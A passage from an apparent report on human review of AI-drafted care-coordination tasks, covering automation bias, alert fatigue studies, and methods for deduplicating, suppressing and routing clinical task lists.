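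It is uncertain whether checking would fall that far. Tajima built a simulation in which errors equal the model's failure rate multiplied by how often people follow the model. It used data from experiments in which lay people predicted the outcomes of speed dates. In one experiment, people agreed with about 75% of the software's predictions when they believed it was 60% accurate, and with 82% when they believed it was 95% accurate. If coordinators' reliance rose as slowly, the update would still cut accepted errors by about 60%.

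Those participants made a series of low-stakes guesses and had not been doing the task routinely for months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who repeatedly approve an AI system's actions stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not estimate how much checking falls. A manager who installs a better model should therefore expect some decline in checking and measure it, since the vendor's accuracy figure does not show how many wrong tasks coordinators catch.

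### Explanations and warnings

The most common remedy is to have the software explain its proposal so that the reviewer can judge the reasoning, but the results are disappointing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

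Drafted tasks often come with a citation, such as the sentence in the discharge summary that supports the task. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how citations affect readers. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

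In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. But the pattern makes sense, since careful readers look for a relevant quotation.

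A citation on a drafted task is still useful because it helps coordinators quickly find what triggered the task. They also have to check for later notes, and software could make this easier by showing those notes beside the citation.

Warnings about particular items have done better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained physicians who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The ratings averaged the judgments of three other language models. Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

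Reading a traffic light takes almost no time, which makes this remedy attractive for a list of 40 tasks. The trial cannot show whether the general accuracy figure or the individual ratings helped. Other models may also detect errors planted by researchers more easily than errors a model makes by itself, especially if all the models misread the same ambiguous note. Coordinators might then see a green light on a wrong task and check it less carefully than they would without the light.

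### Written reasons and deciding first

Another plausible remedy is to require a written reason for each decision, though none of these trials tested it. Requiring reasons only for dismissals encourages coordinators to accept tasks, as the earlier section on review times described. Requiring them for acceptances as well would take about 10 minutes a day for 40 tasks, at 15 seconds each. The reason should include something that the draft does not contain, such as the date of the last contact with the patient. Otherwise the coordinator can copy the software's reason without opening the record.

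Reviewers can also decide what they would do before they see the proposal, so that it doesn't become their starting point. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial of 70 American physicians working on diagnostic cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

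The study did not show a benefit from deciding first, but the test favored the opposite order. The AI's average score was slightly higher than either group's, so physicians usually gained by following it, and the researchers had not planted errors for them to resist. The AI's supposedly independent opinion also showed signs of following what the physician had typed in, so a team that wants a separate check should keep the coordinator's answer out of the software.

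Two other experiments suggest that deciding before seeing the AI's answer offers only partial protection. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all did so, yet they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in about a third of the cases where this could happen. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images before seeing an AI estimate. They then switched to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off in 67 of 560 assessments, and in 38 of those 67 they had been right the first time. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

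Physicians in Everett and colleagues' study took an average of 688 seconds per case when they decided first, compared with 631 when the AI went first. The difference was not significant either, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. The same proportional increases would add 18 to 29 minutes to a day of 40 five-minute reviews. The added time could be much greater for coordinators, because the physicians worked from short written cases, while a coordinator would have to read enough of the record to work out what the patient needs.

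For most lists, that is too much work to do for every task. It makes more sense for tasks where an error could cause serious harm. Unlike the other remedies, it may also help coordinators notice a need that the software left out, because they read the record without a draft.

A simpler option is for the software to point to the relevant passage without drafting a task. The coordinator would see that a discharge summary mentions a lung nodule and decide what to book. This gives up the time that drafting is supposed to save, but that saving may be small. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would have spent writing their own. A team could time both versions on the same few dozen summaries before deciding whether to use drafts.

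## How repeated and irrelevant items lower response, and what that does to patients

Coordinators who work from risk scores may dismiss needed tasks along with unneeded ones. At the lower threshold in the staffing example, only 14% of tasks were needed, and many of the unneeded ones could reappear the next day. The best evidence on how people respond to repeated and irrelevant items comes from studies of doctors and nurse practitioners who received reminders and drug alerts while seeing patients.

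### Reminders in New York health centers

Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 1,266,325 clinical reminders and 326,203 drug alerts. The reminders are closer to a coordinator's tasks. They usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record, and they were for specific actions, such as a flu vaccine or a cancer screening test. The researchers counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the linked set of orders.

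The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders. After adjustment for other differences, clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each extra reminder they received per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). This is a relative fall, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept about 14% at four and 10% at five.

If the extra reminders caused the fall in acceptance, adding reminders can reduce the number that clinicians act on. At three reminders per visit and 20% acceptance, a clinician acts on 0.60 reminders per visit. At four reminders and 14% acceptance, the clinician acts on slightly fewer, 0.56 per visit, despite having one more to deal with.

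Repeated reminders were also associated with lower acceptance. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient in the same year, and about 26% of the median clinician's reminders were repeats. Acceptance was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in this share. Clinicians with an above-median share of repeats accepted 17% of their reminders, compared with 25% for the others.

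A clinician's first decision about a reminder strongly predicted the later ones. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its later appearances for that patient, compared with 52% for those who first accepted it.

The researchers had also expected clinicians with more patients or more visits a year to accept fewer reminders, but neither made a significant difference. Clinicians with an above-median number of visits accepted 21.8% of reminders, compared with 20.6% for the others.

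The drug alerts are less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%, a difference that remained after adjustment. The two professions did not differ significantly in their response to reminders, so the study gives little reason to think that coordinators with a nursing background would be less affected by a long list.

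### What the measures can and cannot show

Nobody could read more than a million alerts to judge which were useful, so the researchers used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. A second reminder about an overdue test is useless if the patient has already refused the test, but it may be valuable if the clinician ran out of time at the last visit.

The causation could also run in the other direction. A clinician who accepts a reminder about a test will usually order the test, so the reminder doesn't come back. A clinician who overrides it may see it again at the next visit because the test is still overdue. Low acceptance would then produce more repeats and more reminders per visit, even if the repeats had no effect on attention.

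Repeats also lower the acceptance rate because each one adds to the number of alerts counted, even if staff respond just as often for each patient. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes an alert that appeared 1.12 times per patient before a redesign and 4.92 times after it. Staff clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so the response per appearance fell from more than half to about 14%.

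This arithmetic could explain part of the fall in acceptance that Ancker and colleagues found. If clinicians never accepted a repeat and paid the same attention to everything else, a five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats would lower their overall acceptance by about 7%. The measured fall was 10%, with a margin of error from 5% to 14%. Clinicians did accept some repeats, so the arithmetic accounts for less than 7%. Still, a manager who sees acceptance falling should check the response per patient before concluding that coordinators have stopped paying attention.

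The lack of an effect from patient numbers also needs careful interpretation. A clinician with 600 visits a year may work fewer days than one with 2,300 and be just as rushed on each. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so their result does not contradict the earlier evidence that people make more mistakes when they work faster.

Contrary to the overload explanation, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured difference explains this, such as how many of the clinicians' patients take many medicines. That is plausible, but unmeasured differences between clinicians could also have affected the results that fit the overload explanation.

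Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial by Baseman and colleagues of public health messages sent by email, fax or text. The odds that recipients remembered a message's content fell by 41% with each additional message per week. The researchers randomised how people received the messages, not how many they received, so unmeasured differences could also explain this result. The finding is also about remembering messages, not acting on tasks.

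### Does response fade with time?

Ancker and colleagues could test for desensitization on only six reminders, which the health centers introduced during the study. Response to only one of them peaked early and then fell. That reminder was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, and the fall was probably seasonal, since more patients would have had the vaccine elsewhere by late winter. Response to two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and response to the remaining three had no clear pattern.

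Six reminders are a small sample. The clinicians also typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have become less responsive to reminders in general before any of the six appeared.

An earlier study, *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012), did find a decline. It followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks as they received alerts about patients who might qualify for a clinical trial. The physicians responded to about half of the alerts at first and 30% to 40% at the end. The rate fell by 2.7% in each time period.

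Ancker and colleagues give the fall in response as 2.7% a week, but Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives it as 2.7% every two weeks. The two-week interval fits the other figures better. Over 36 weeks, a 2.7% fall every two weeks would take the response from 50% to about 31%, while a 2.7% fall every week would take it to 19%, well below the reported range.

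The decline is real but hard to interpret. According to Fierce Healthcare, the study covered 907 alerts, which is about five per physician, or one every seven weeks. That is not much repetition, and few people would call it overload. Physicians may have referred their most suitable patients early, or lost interest in a trial that did little for their own work. Health Data Management's *Study* adds that referrals fell faster than responses, so physicians kept answering alerts after they had become less likely to refer anyone.

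*Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* reports a more recent trial with far more repetition, in which alerts asked hospital prescribers to enrol patients with heart failure in a study of fluid restriction. Over six months in 2023, 216 prescribers received 1,191 alerts about 145 eligible admissions and enrolled 23 patients, or one for every 52 alerts. On days when they received one of these alerts, prescribers also saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts.

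Half of the enrolled patients had generated no more than two alerts before a prescriber enrolled them. Across all patients, the median was 12 alerts at first and 6 after the researchers changed the protocol. Most of the later repeats therefore seem to have achieved little. Some of this difference would exist anyway, though, because there was no reason to keep alerting prescribers about a patient who had already enrolled.

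Staff can also cause repeats by postponing a task. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians who postponed an alert about smoking saved no time compared with those who completed it, partly because the alert came back.

### Why comparisons between hospitals miss the effect

In the research that Ancker and colleagues review, hospitals with more alerts don't have higher override rates, although we might expect them to if too many alerts lower response. A 2006 systematic review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug alerts, with no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Bryant and colleagues (2014) also found no correlation.

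These results are weaker evidence against alert fatigue than they appear. One hospital might show its clinicians 10 alerts a day, most of them trivial, while another shows 50 that its pharmacists have chosen carefully. Clinicians in both might override 90%. Adding 20 more alerts could still lower the response in either hospital, but comparing the two would not show this.

Studies of one hospital before and after a change have a different weakness, because the override rate can fall when alerts are removed even if staff pay no more attention to those that remain. In a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts, the share that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. Suppose that pharmacists had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital then removed 50 that they always overrode. They would now override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without treating any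 alert differently. To find out whether attention has improved, a hospital has to compare responses to the same alerts before and after the change.

### A depression alert at UCLA

*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) examined how physicians responded to one alert as the number of other alerts around it changed. At UCLA Health, a Los Angeles health system, many patients fill in a depression questionnaire before they see the doctor. A score that suggested at least mild depression triggered an alert at the side of the physician's screen, which the physician could leave untouched and keep working. The study counted a response if the physician used the alert to add a diagnosis, open clinical guidance, or record that the patient had started treatment, was already receiving it or had refused it.

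The researchers examined 55,649 visits to 418 physicians over 41 months. For each visit, they counted how many non-drug alerts the physician had seen in the previous 90 days.

| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Adjusted response to the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125 to 333 | 42% |
| 334 to 720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

The depression alert had a clear trigger and offered a suitable answer for most patients, yet physicians who had recently seen the most alerts responded to it about half as often as those who had seen the fewest. Unneeded tasks on a coordinator's list could likewise lower the response to needed ones, which is the most worrying possibility that research on alert fatigue raises for such lists.

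Other alerts during the same visit had a smaller effect. Physicians responded to 35% of depression alerts that appeared alone and to about 30% of those that appeared with three or more others. The difference was significant only for physicians in the two middle groups. Murad and colleagues suggest that physicians in the highest group were already responding so rarely that a few more alerts did not lower their response further.

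The study is stronger than Ancker and colleagues' in one respect, because a separate analysis controlled for lasting differences between physicians, in effect comparing each physician's response at times of high and low exposure. The results hardly changed, so a general dislike of alerts among the busiest physicians cannot explain them.

A more serious problem is that the article's list of adjustments does not include the date, so anything else that changed gradually after mid-2019 could have contributed to the decline in response. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts shown with the depression alert doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2 per visit. The response then declined gradually over many months while the 90-day counts rose. Physicians might also have grown tired of the depression alert itself, although their response had held steady at 50% to 60% from September 2017 to January 2019.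 If familiarity alone were enough to lower the response, it should have started to fall in those 16 months.

Even the shorter list in the staffing example, with about 17 tasks a day, would give a coordinator more than 1,000 tasks in 90 days, well into the highest group. But working through tasks is a large part of a coordinator's job, whereas the alerts drew physicians' attention away from the patient in the room, so the study is not a basis for setting a limit for coordinators. A team could repeat the analysis by choosing one kind of task that is nearly always needed and tracking the response to it as the rest of the list grows or shrinks.

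Together, the studies favor overload over desensitization as the explanation for lower response, but not decisively. Ancker and colleagues had only six new reminders to test, and Embi and Leonard found that response declined even with very few alerts.

### Bad timing and irrelevance

Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors between August 2024 and March 2025. The doctors objected when alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived at once, but rarely complained about the number of alerts alone. Some described allergy and interaction warnings about drugs the patient was already taking. One said a single patient encounter could trigger up to 10 alerts, which made it hard to tell which ones deserved attention.

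Timing was a frequent complaint. One doctor described opening a record for another reason and getting an alert to update the patient's resuscitation plan. The doctor dismissed it, although the plan may well have needed updating. A coordinator could have the same trouble with a task that appears on Monday when the clinic that takes the booking is open only on Thursdays. The task is needed, but the coordinator would keep seeing it for three days before being able to act on it.

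Responsibility also affected attention. Some doctors valued alerts about discharge medication, even though they often disregarded them, because they would be responsible for any mistake. Doctors gave lower priority to alerts sent to a whole team. One said, "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job." New doctors also learned from watching colleagues dismiss alerts. Both findings matter for coordinators who share a list. A new coordinator will probably pick up the team's habits in the first week.

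Several doctors described something very like desensitization. One said that after an alert had appeared 20 times in a day, its color no longer mattered. Another said that people became more careful after an error, then gradually became less careful again. These accounts seem to conflict with Ancker and colleagues' finding, but monthly average acceptance rates could easily miss a decline within one day or a few careful weeks after a mistake.

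The interviews are good evidence of what annoys doctors but weaker evidence of what makes them miss things, because doctors can't describe alerts they didn't notice. The doctors all worked in urban Australian hospitals, and as far as the researchers knew, none of their alerts came from AI. Newton and colleagues suggest that AI-based alerts might be more relevant but harder to interpret, or that doctors might accept them automatically.

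Research on hospital nurses describes similar problems with false alarms, so the pattern is not confined to doctors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients' vital signs, found 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive ones and 4 a mixture. Staff in some hospitals ignored or switched off alarms that might have indicated a deteriorating patient. These counts do not show how large the effects were.

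People respond much better when an alert is usually right. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial of alerts about a group of blood thinners, limited to clear errors that experts agreed on. Prescribers changed the order after 83 of 243 alerts (34%), while the drug alerts in New York had an acceptance rate below 1%. The two studies measured response differently and the pilot was small, but the gap is so large that the alerts' relevance probably explains part of it.

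### Why a high override rate does not prove harm

The override rate alone does not show how well a coordinator reviews tasks. Suppose a list has 46 tasks, of which 6 are needed. A coordinator who checks every record and makes no mistakes will accept those 6 and dismiss the other 40, an override rate of 87%. A coordinator who opens no records and accepts 6 tasks at random will have the same override rate, but will dismiss about 5 of the 6 needed tasks on average. Someone has to compare the decisions with the records to see the difference.

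Healthcare IT Today's *Alert fatigue it may be worse than you thought* (2017) describes a study of drug alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital, in which about 60% of overrides were appropriate. For alerts about duplicate drugs, the figure was 98%. A clinician who overrode every duplicate alert unread would have been wrong only about once in 50 times, but the same habit with other kinds of alert would have been much more dangerous. Anyone interpreting the override rate therefore needs to break it down by type of task first.

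Not responding to an alert can also be reasonable when the clinician is already dealing with the problem. In Murad and colleagues' study, psychiatrists responded to only 8% of depression alerts, compared with 35% for internists. The psychiatrists were probably already discussing depression with the patient and saw no need to respond to the alert.

Low response is sometimes the software's fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists faulty logic, incorrect medical content and conflicts between alerts as causes of malfunction, and reports that malfunctions lead to overrides. If a task list keeps proposing a test that the clinic no longer offers, coordinators will rightly override the suggestion every time.

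An inappropriate override does not always injure the patient. A pharmacist may catch the mistake, or the patient may take two interacting drugs without ill effect. If clinicians override 900 of 1,000 alerts and 40% of those overrides are inappropriate, there are 360 inappropriate overrides. If one in 100 of these injures a patient, 3 or 4 patients are harmed, but if the rate is one in 1,000, the expected number is less than one. Researchers therefore cannot use the share of inappropriate overrides to estimate how many patients are harmed unless they also track what happens to those patients.

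Ancker and colleagues cite earlier reports linking overrides to medication errors and serious adverse events, including death, when clinicians ignored important information. They also cite a small chart review by Miller and colleagues (2011) of interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner. Experts judged which overrides were inappropriate, and the only factor associated with these was the number of noncritical alerts that had appeared at the same time. This is more direct evidence than a falling acceptance rate because it connects unimportant alerts with wrong decisions about important ones, but it does not show that patients were injured.

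### Missed test results

In a 2013 survey by Singh and colleagues, answered by nearly 2,600 primary care practitioners, 87% considered the number of alerts excessive and 70% said they received more than they could manage effectively. Some 56% thought the notification system made it possible to miss results, and 30% said they had personally missed test results in a way that delayed a patient's care. Khairat, Dukkipati and colleagues (2018) summarise these figures in *The Impact of Visualization Dashboards on Quality of Care and Clinician Satisfaction*.

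The 30% is a share of practitioners, so the survey shows that missing an important result was a common experience but not how often results were missed. A doctor who receives 56 alerts a day, the average in the 2012 logs described earlier, receives more than 12,000 in 220 working days. Someone who missed one important result among them and someone who missed 50 would both be counted in the 30%.

The true share could be higher, because practitioners can report only the misses they later discovered. A patient may have moved to another doctor before anyone noticed the result. It could also be lower, because people who feel overwhelmed by alerts may be more likely to answer such a survey and to blame the alerts for a mistake that had another cause.

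People's impressions of software can also differ from its measured performance. Fletcher, Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Workload and workflow implications*, reviewed 87 studies of decision support in general practice, most of which relied on clinicians' own reports. In one example, from a group of American children's clinics, about half of those surveyed said the software slowed the clinic down, although informal timing in one clinic had found no significant delay. In another, physicians at a Canadian clinic complained that an imaging tool responded too slowly, but the measured delay was under a second. The practitioners in the 2013 survey may still have been right, but it would be unwise to set a caseload from complaints alone.

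### Diagnostic delays in the Veterans Affairs system

Investigations of individual cases can show how a missed notification led to a late diagnosis. In *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, Powell, Sittig and colleagues (2020) examined root-cause analyses from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which hospitals carry out after an incident to find out why it happened. In 88 of 214 reports of outpatient delays from 2013 to mid-2018, they found that technology had contributed to a delayed diagnosis.

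The delayed diagnoses included 55 cancers and 10 infections. In the 69 cases with enough information to calculate the delay, the median was six months and the longest was five years. In 64 of the 88 cases, the main failure was inadequate follow-up of an abnormal test result.

One clinician who was covering for a colleague received more than 200 notifications in a day and then missed an abnormal result. At 52 seconds each, the pace estimated from the 2012 logs, 200 notifications would take nearly three hours. Another clinician received more than 100 a day and also missed results. A third processed several results at once, overlooked a positive stool test and did not order the colonoscopy that should have followed.

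The investigators found notification fatigue or information overload in 20 of the 88 cases. Other problems were nearly as common, and a single case could involve several of them.

| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Notification sent but nobody acted on it | 34 |
| Notification fatigue or information overload | 20 |
| Inadequate cover for absent staff | 18 |
| Notification never generated | 15 |
| Unclear who was responsible for follow-up | 11 |

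A shorter list would not have helped in the 15 cases where the system never sent a notification. It would have helped little in the 11 cases where responsibility was unclear, unless someone had also decided who should act. In one of those, a primary care doctor and a specialist both received a biopsy result and neither took appropriate action. The problems with covering for absent staff involved coordinators, nurses and clerks as well as doctors.

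These reports cannot show how much the risk of missing a result rises with the number of notifications, because staff reported the incidents voluntarily and there was no comparison group. Other clinicians may have received 200 notifications in a day and missed nothing, while some who missed a result may have received few. To estimate the risk, researchers would need notification counts for days when clinicians missed a result and days when they did not. Powell and colleagues also warn that local investigators tend to stop once they have found a human error, so software design problems may have gone unrecorded.

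In five cases, the hospital already had something close to a coordinator's task list. Software had listed patients with high-risk results, such as positive hepatitis C tests, for a clinical team to follow up. In one case, a nurse reviewing such a list noticed a positive stool test and told the doctor to order a colonoscopy. The list eventually led to follow-up in these cases, but the patients were still diagnosed late.

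## Shortening, ranking and routing the list

Coordinators who receive more tasks than they can properly review need a shorter list. Removing repeats, merging tasks for the same patient and suppressing work that someone else is doing can shorten it while losing few needed tasks. Higher thresholds and daily caps are riskier because they nearly always leave some needed tasks unreviewed. Coordinators cannot see hidden tasks, so the software has to keep a record of everything it removes.

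### Removing repeats

Software that recalculates a patient's risk many times a day can send the same alert each time. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes a model that updates every 20 minutes and pages staff when a hospital patient's risk of deterioration passes a threshold. After each page, the software silences that patient's notifications for six hours. Without the pause, a patient who stayed above the threshold could trigger 18 pages in that time.

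A six-hour pause after each page can hide a patient who is getting worse. A patient whose score is just above the threshold at 8 a.m. and far above it at 9 a.m. would not trigger a second page until 2 p.m. Ending the pause early when the score rises by a set amount would reduce this risk. A hospital can check how often patients get worse unnoticed by counting those who went to intensive care during a pause.

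A task on a coordinator's list is a repeat if it has the same patient, proposed action and trigger as an earlier one. If a coordinator dismissed a call on Monday because the patient had refused the test, the software could hold back repeats of that task for a month. It should not match tasks on patient and action alone, because a second abnormal blood result may lead to the same proposed call as the first but still give the coordinator new information.

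When the AI lists the same task again before anyone has reviewed it, the software should keep the original and its date. If the software replaces the original with a new copy each day, a task that has waited two weeks will look one day old.

### Merging tasks for one patient

At the Maasstad Hospital in Rotterdam, patients with high blood pressure take readings at home and send them in through an app. The software raises an alert when one reading is extreme, a series of readings is off target, or the patient misses a measurement. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,646 alerts that needed a nurse among 174 patients over the year to May 2023. The nurses handled all of a patient's alerts from one day together, which reduced the number of entries by 42%, to 2,101.

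Merging a patient's tasks lets the reviewer open the record and confirm the patient only once, but each task still needs its own check. If these steps take one minute of a five-minute review, three merged tasks take 13 minutes instead of 15. A manager who counted them as one five-minute task would set the caseload far too high.

Merging can also hide an urgent result among routine reminders, especially if one click closes them all. The merged entry should take the priority of its most urgent task, and the software should require a separate decision on each task. If coordinators close entries with three tasks as quickly as entries with one, they are probably not checking all three.

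### Suppressing what is already being handled

The Rotterdam software handled most alerts without a nurse, usually by sending the patient an automatic message. Van Steenkiste and colleagues put the share at around 86% in their discussion, but their results show 13,647 of 17,293 alerts, or 79%. The 86% figure appears elsewhere in the results, as the share of those automatically processed alerts that concerned missed measurements.

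Even 79% overstates the saving. Patients were supposed to take four readings a day during measurement weeks, and each missed reading could raise an alert. Excluding alerts about missed readings, the software handled 1,878 of 5,247 alerts, or 36%. A vendor could raise its automation rate by generating more trivial alerts for the software to close.

Hospitals also suppress alerts when a patient is already getting the care the alert would prompt. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, uses Epic's deterioration model to notify rapid-response teams on their phones when a patient's score passes 60. According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), the software withholds the notification if the patient is receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid-response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

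These rules avoid sending a team to a bedside where another team is already working. But a recent sepsis alert shows only that the software sent it, and it is possible that nobody came.

Similar rules could suppress a coordinator's task when the patient is in hospital, has an appointment booked or spoke to a colleague yesterday. A task could stay suppressed after the reason has ended, so each rule needs an event that brings the task back, such as discharge from hospital or a cancelled appointment. For a booked scan, the software should wait until the appointment date and then check that the scan took place. Reviewing a monthly sample of suppressed tasks would show how often the care that justified suppressing them never happened.

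### Adjusting thresholds for individual patients

A few patients can generate much of a team's work. In Rotterdam, 25 of the 174 patients accounted for 45% of the entries that nurses handled. When staff reviewed these 25 patients, they found reasons to change something for 13.

Three patients could have a different alert threshold, for example because they could not tolerate stronger blood pressure drugs and their doctors had accepted higher readings. Changing these three thresholds would have removed 265 alerts, or 7% of the nurses' total. Another three patients received more instruction on taking measurements. The remaining seven left the program and went back to ordinary appointments because they lacked the digital skills or could not keep to the measurement schedule. Their departure also shortens the list, but they still need care, and a manager who looked only at alert counts would not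 know whether they got it.

A personal threshold can hide a later change in the patient's condition. Someone whose doctor accepted a reading of 175 in March may have developed kidney disease by September. The record should give the reason for the threshold, the doctor who agreed to it and its expiry date.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues also simulated higher thresholds for everyone, using alerts triggered by a single extreme reading. They replayed the year's readings and counted the alerts that would have remained.

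| | Diastolic pressure | Systolic pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, old and new (mmHg) | 105 to 110 | 170 to 180 |
| Alerts at the old threshold | 1,023 | 873 |
| Alerts removed | 481 (47%) | 471 (54%) |
| Share leading to clinical action, old and new | 29% to 33% | 29% to 32% |
| Alerts with clinical action removed (derived) | about 118 of 297 | about 124 of 253 |

The share of alerts leading to clinical action (a phone call or message to the patient, with or without a change of treatment) rose only slightly, from 29% to 33%. The researchers concluded from this that the change appeared relatively safe, but such a small rise suggests that the higher diastolic threshold also removed many alerts that needed action. If it had removed only alerts that needed no action, the share would have risen to 55%. The actual figure is much closer to the 29% expected if alerts had been removed at random.

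The last row of the table is derived from the researchers' percentages and matches their estimated time savings. Across both measurements, the higher thresholds would have removed about 242 (44%) of the 550 alerts that led to clinical action.

This does not mean that 242 patients would have gone without treatment, because several alerts could lead to one phone call and only about a third of the nurses' clinical actions changed the treatment. The software would also have continued to raise alerts when a series of readings was off target, but the simulation cannot show how many of the lost alerts these would have replaced.

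It also cannot show what happens to patients when the nurse does not call, because the researchers extracted no clinical data. They report no adverse events such as emergency admissions since the program began, but the nurses were using the old thresholds during that time. To learn whether the higher thresholds are safe, the hospital would have to introduce them for randomly chosen patients and, months later, compare their blood pressure and admissions with those of the other patients.

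The estimated saving of 5,973 minutes, about 100 hours a year, is probably too high as well. The researchers assumed 5 minutes for an administrative action and 10 for a clinical one, and counted each alert separately. But the nurses handled a day's alerts together, so if one alert were removed, they would often still have to open the record for another.

### Sending tasks to the right role

Coordinators can save review time by passing on tasks that someone else does better, such as a drug question for a pharmacist or a transport booking for a clerk. The software needs to recognise these tasks before anyone reviews them. In Rotterdam, 77% of the entries were handled administratively with no clinical consequence, but a nurse usually had to look at the readings to know that. A clerk could more easily have taken the 277 alerts about missed measurements, which made up 8% of the total.

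Routing can send a task to a queue that nobody watches. For example, moving tasks to a pharmacist shortens the coordinator's list, but the pharmacist may not know that the new queue exists. A manager can spot this by checking the age of the oldest task in each queue, including queues outside the team, and the number of tasks that come back.

RWJBarnabas routed its deterioration alerts to rapid-response teams instead of the bedside nurse or attending physician (Becker's Hospital Review, *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*). Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of the system's hospitals and found that mortality fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). After risk adjustment, the odds of death were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82). The share of hospital stays with a rapid-response call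 rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

Pennic writes that the study "proved" the notifications reduced deaths, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove this because anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, warned that simultaneous events may strongly distort such studies of early warning scores. RWJBarnabas was also completing its move to Epic's record system, with the last stage planned for October 2024. A new record system can change how often staff enter vital signs, which are used to calculate the score that classifies patients as high-risk.

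The fall from 23.1% to 18.6% gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 0.76. Adjustment moved it to 0.82, so the later patients were probably less ill by the available measures. They may also have differed in ways that nobody measured.

The effect is also surprisingly large. Even the adjusted result implies about 3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, although only 12 more per 100 received a rapid-response call. If the extra calls alone were responsible, roughly one in four would have prevented a death. Earlier calls for other patients may also have helped, and the researchers credit staff education and greater awareness along with the notifications. The study is therefore better evidence for the whole program than for any one part of it, and it cannot show whether the suppression rules were safe.

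Stanford's evaluation of the same Epic model used a stronger design, comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* found fewer escalations of care among patients above the threshold. Stanford counted rapid-response calls as escalations, so the increase in these calls that RWJBarnabas presents as a success would have counted against the program at Stanford.

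### A color display instead of an alert

The CONCERN trial tested a system that showed staff a patient's risk without sending them anything to answer. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check and document more often, and Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the system turns these patterns into an hourly risk score. Staff saw the score as green, yellow or red.

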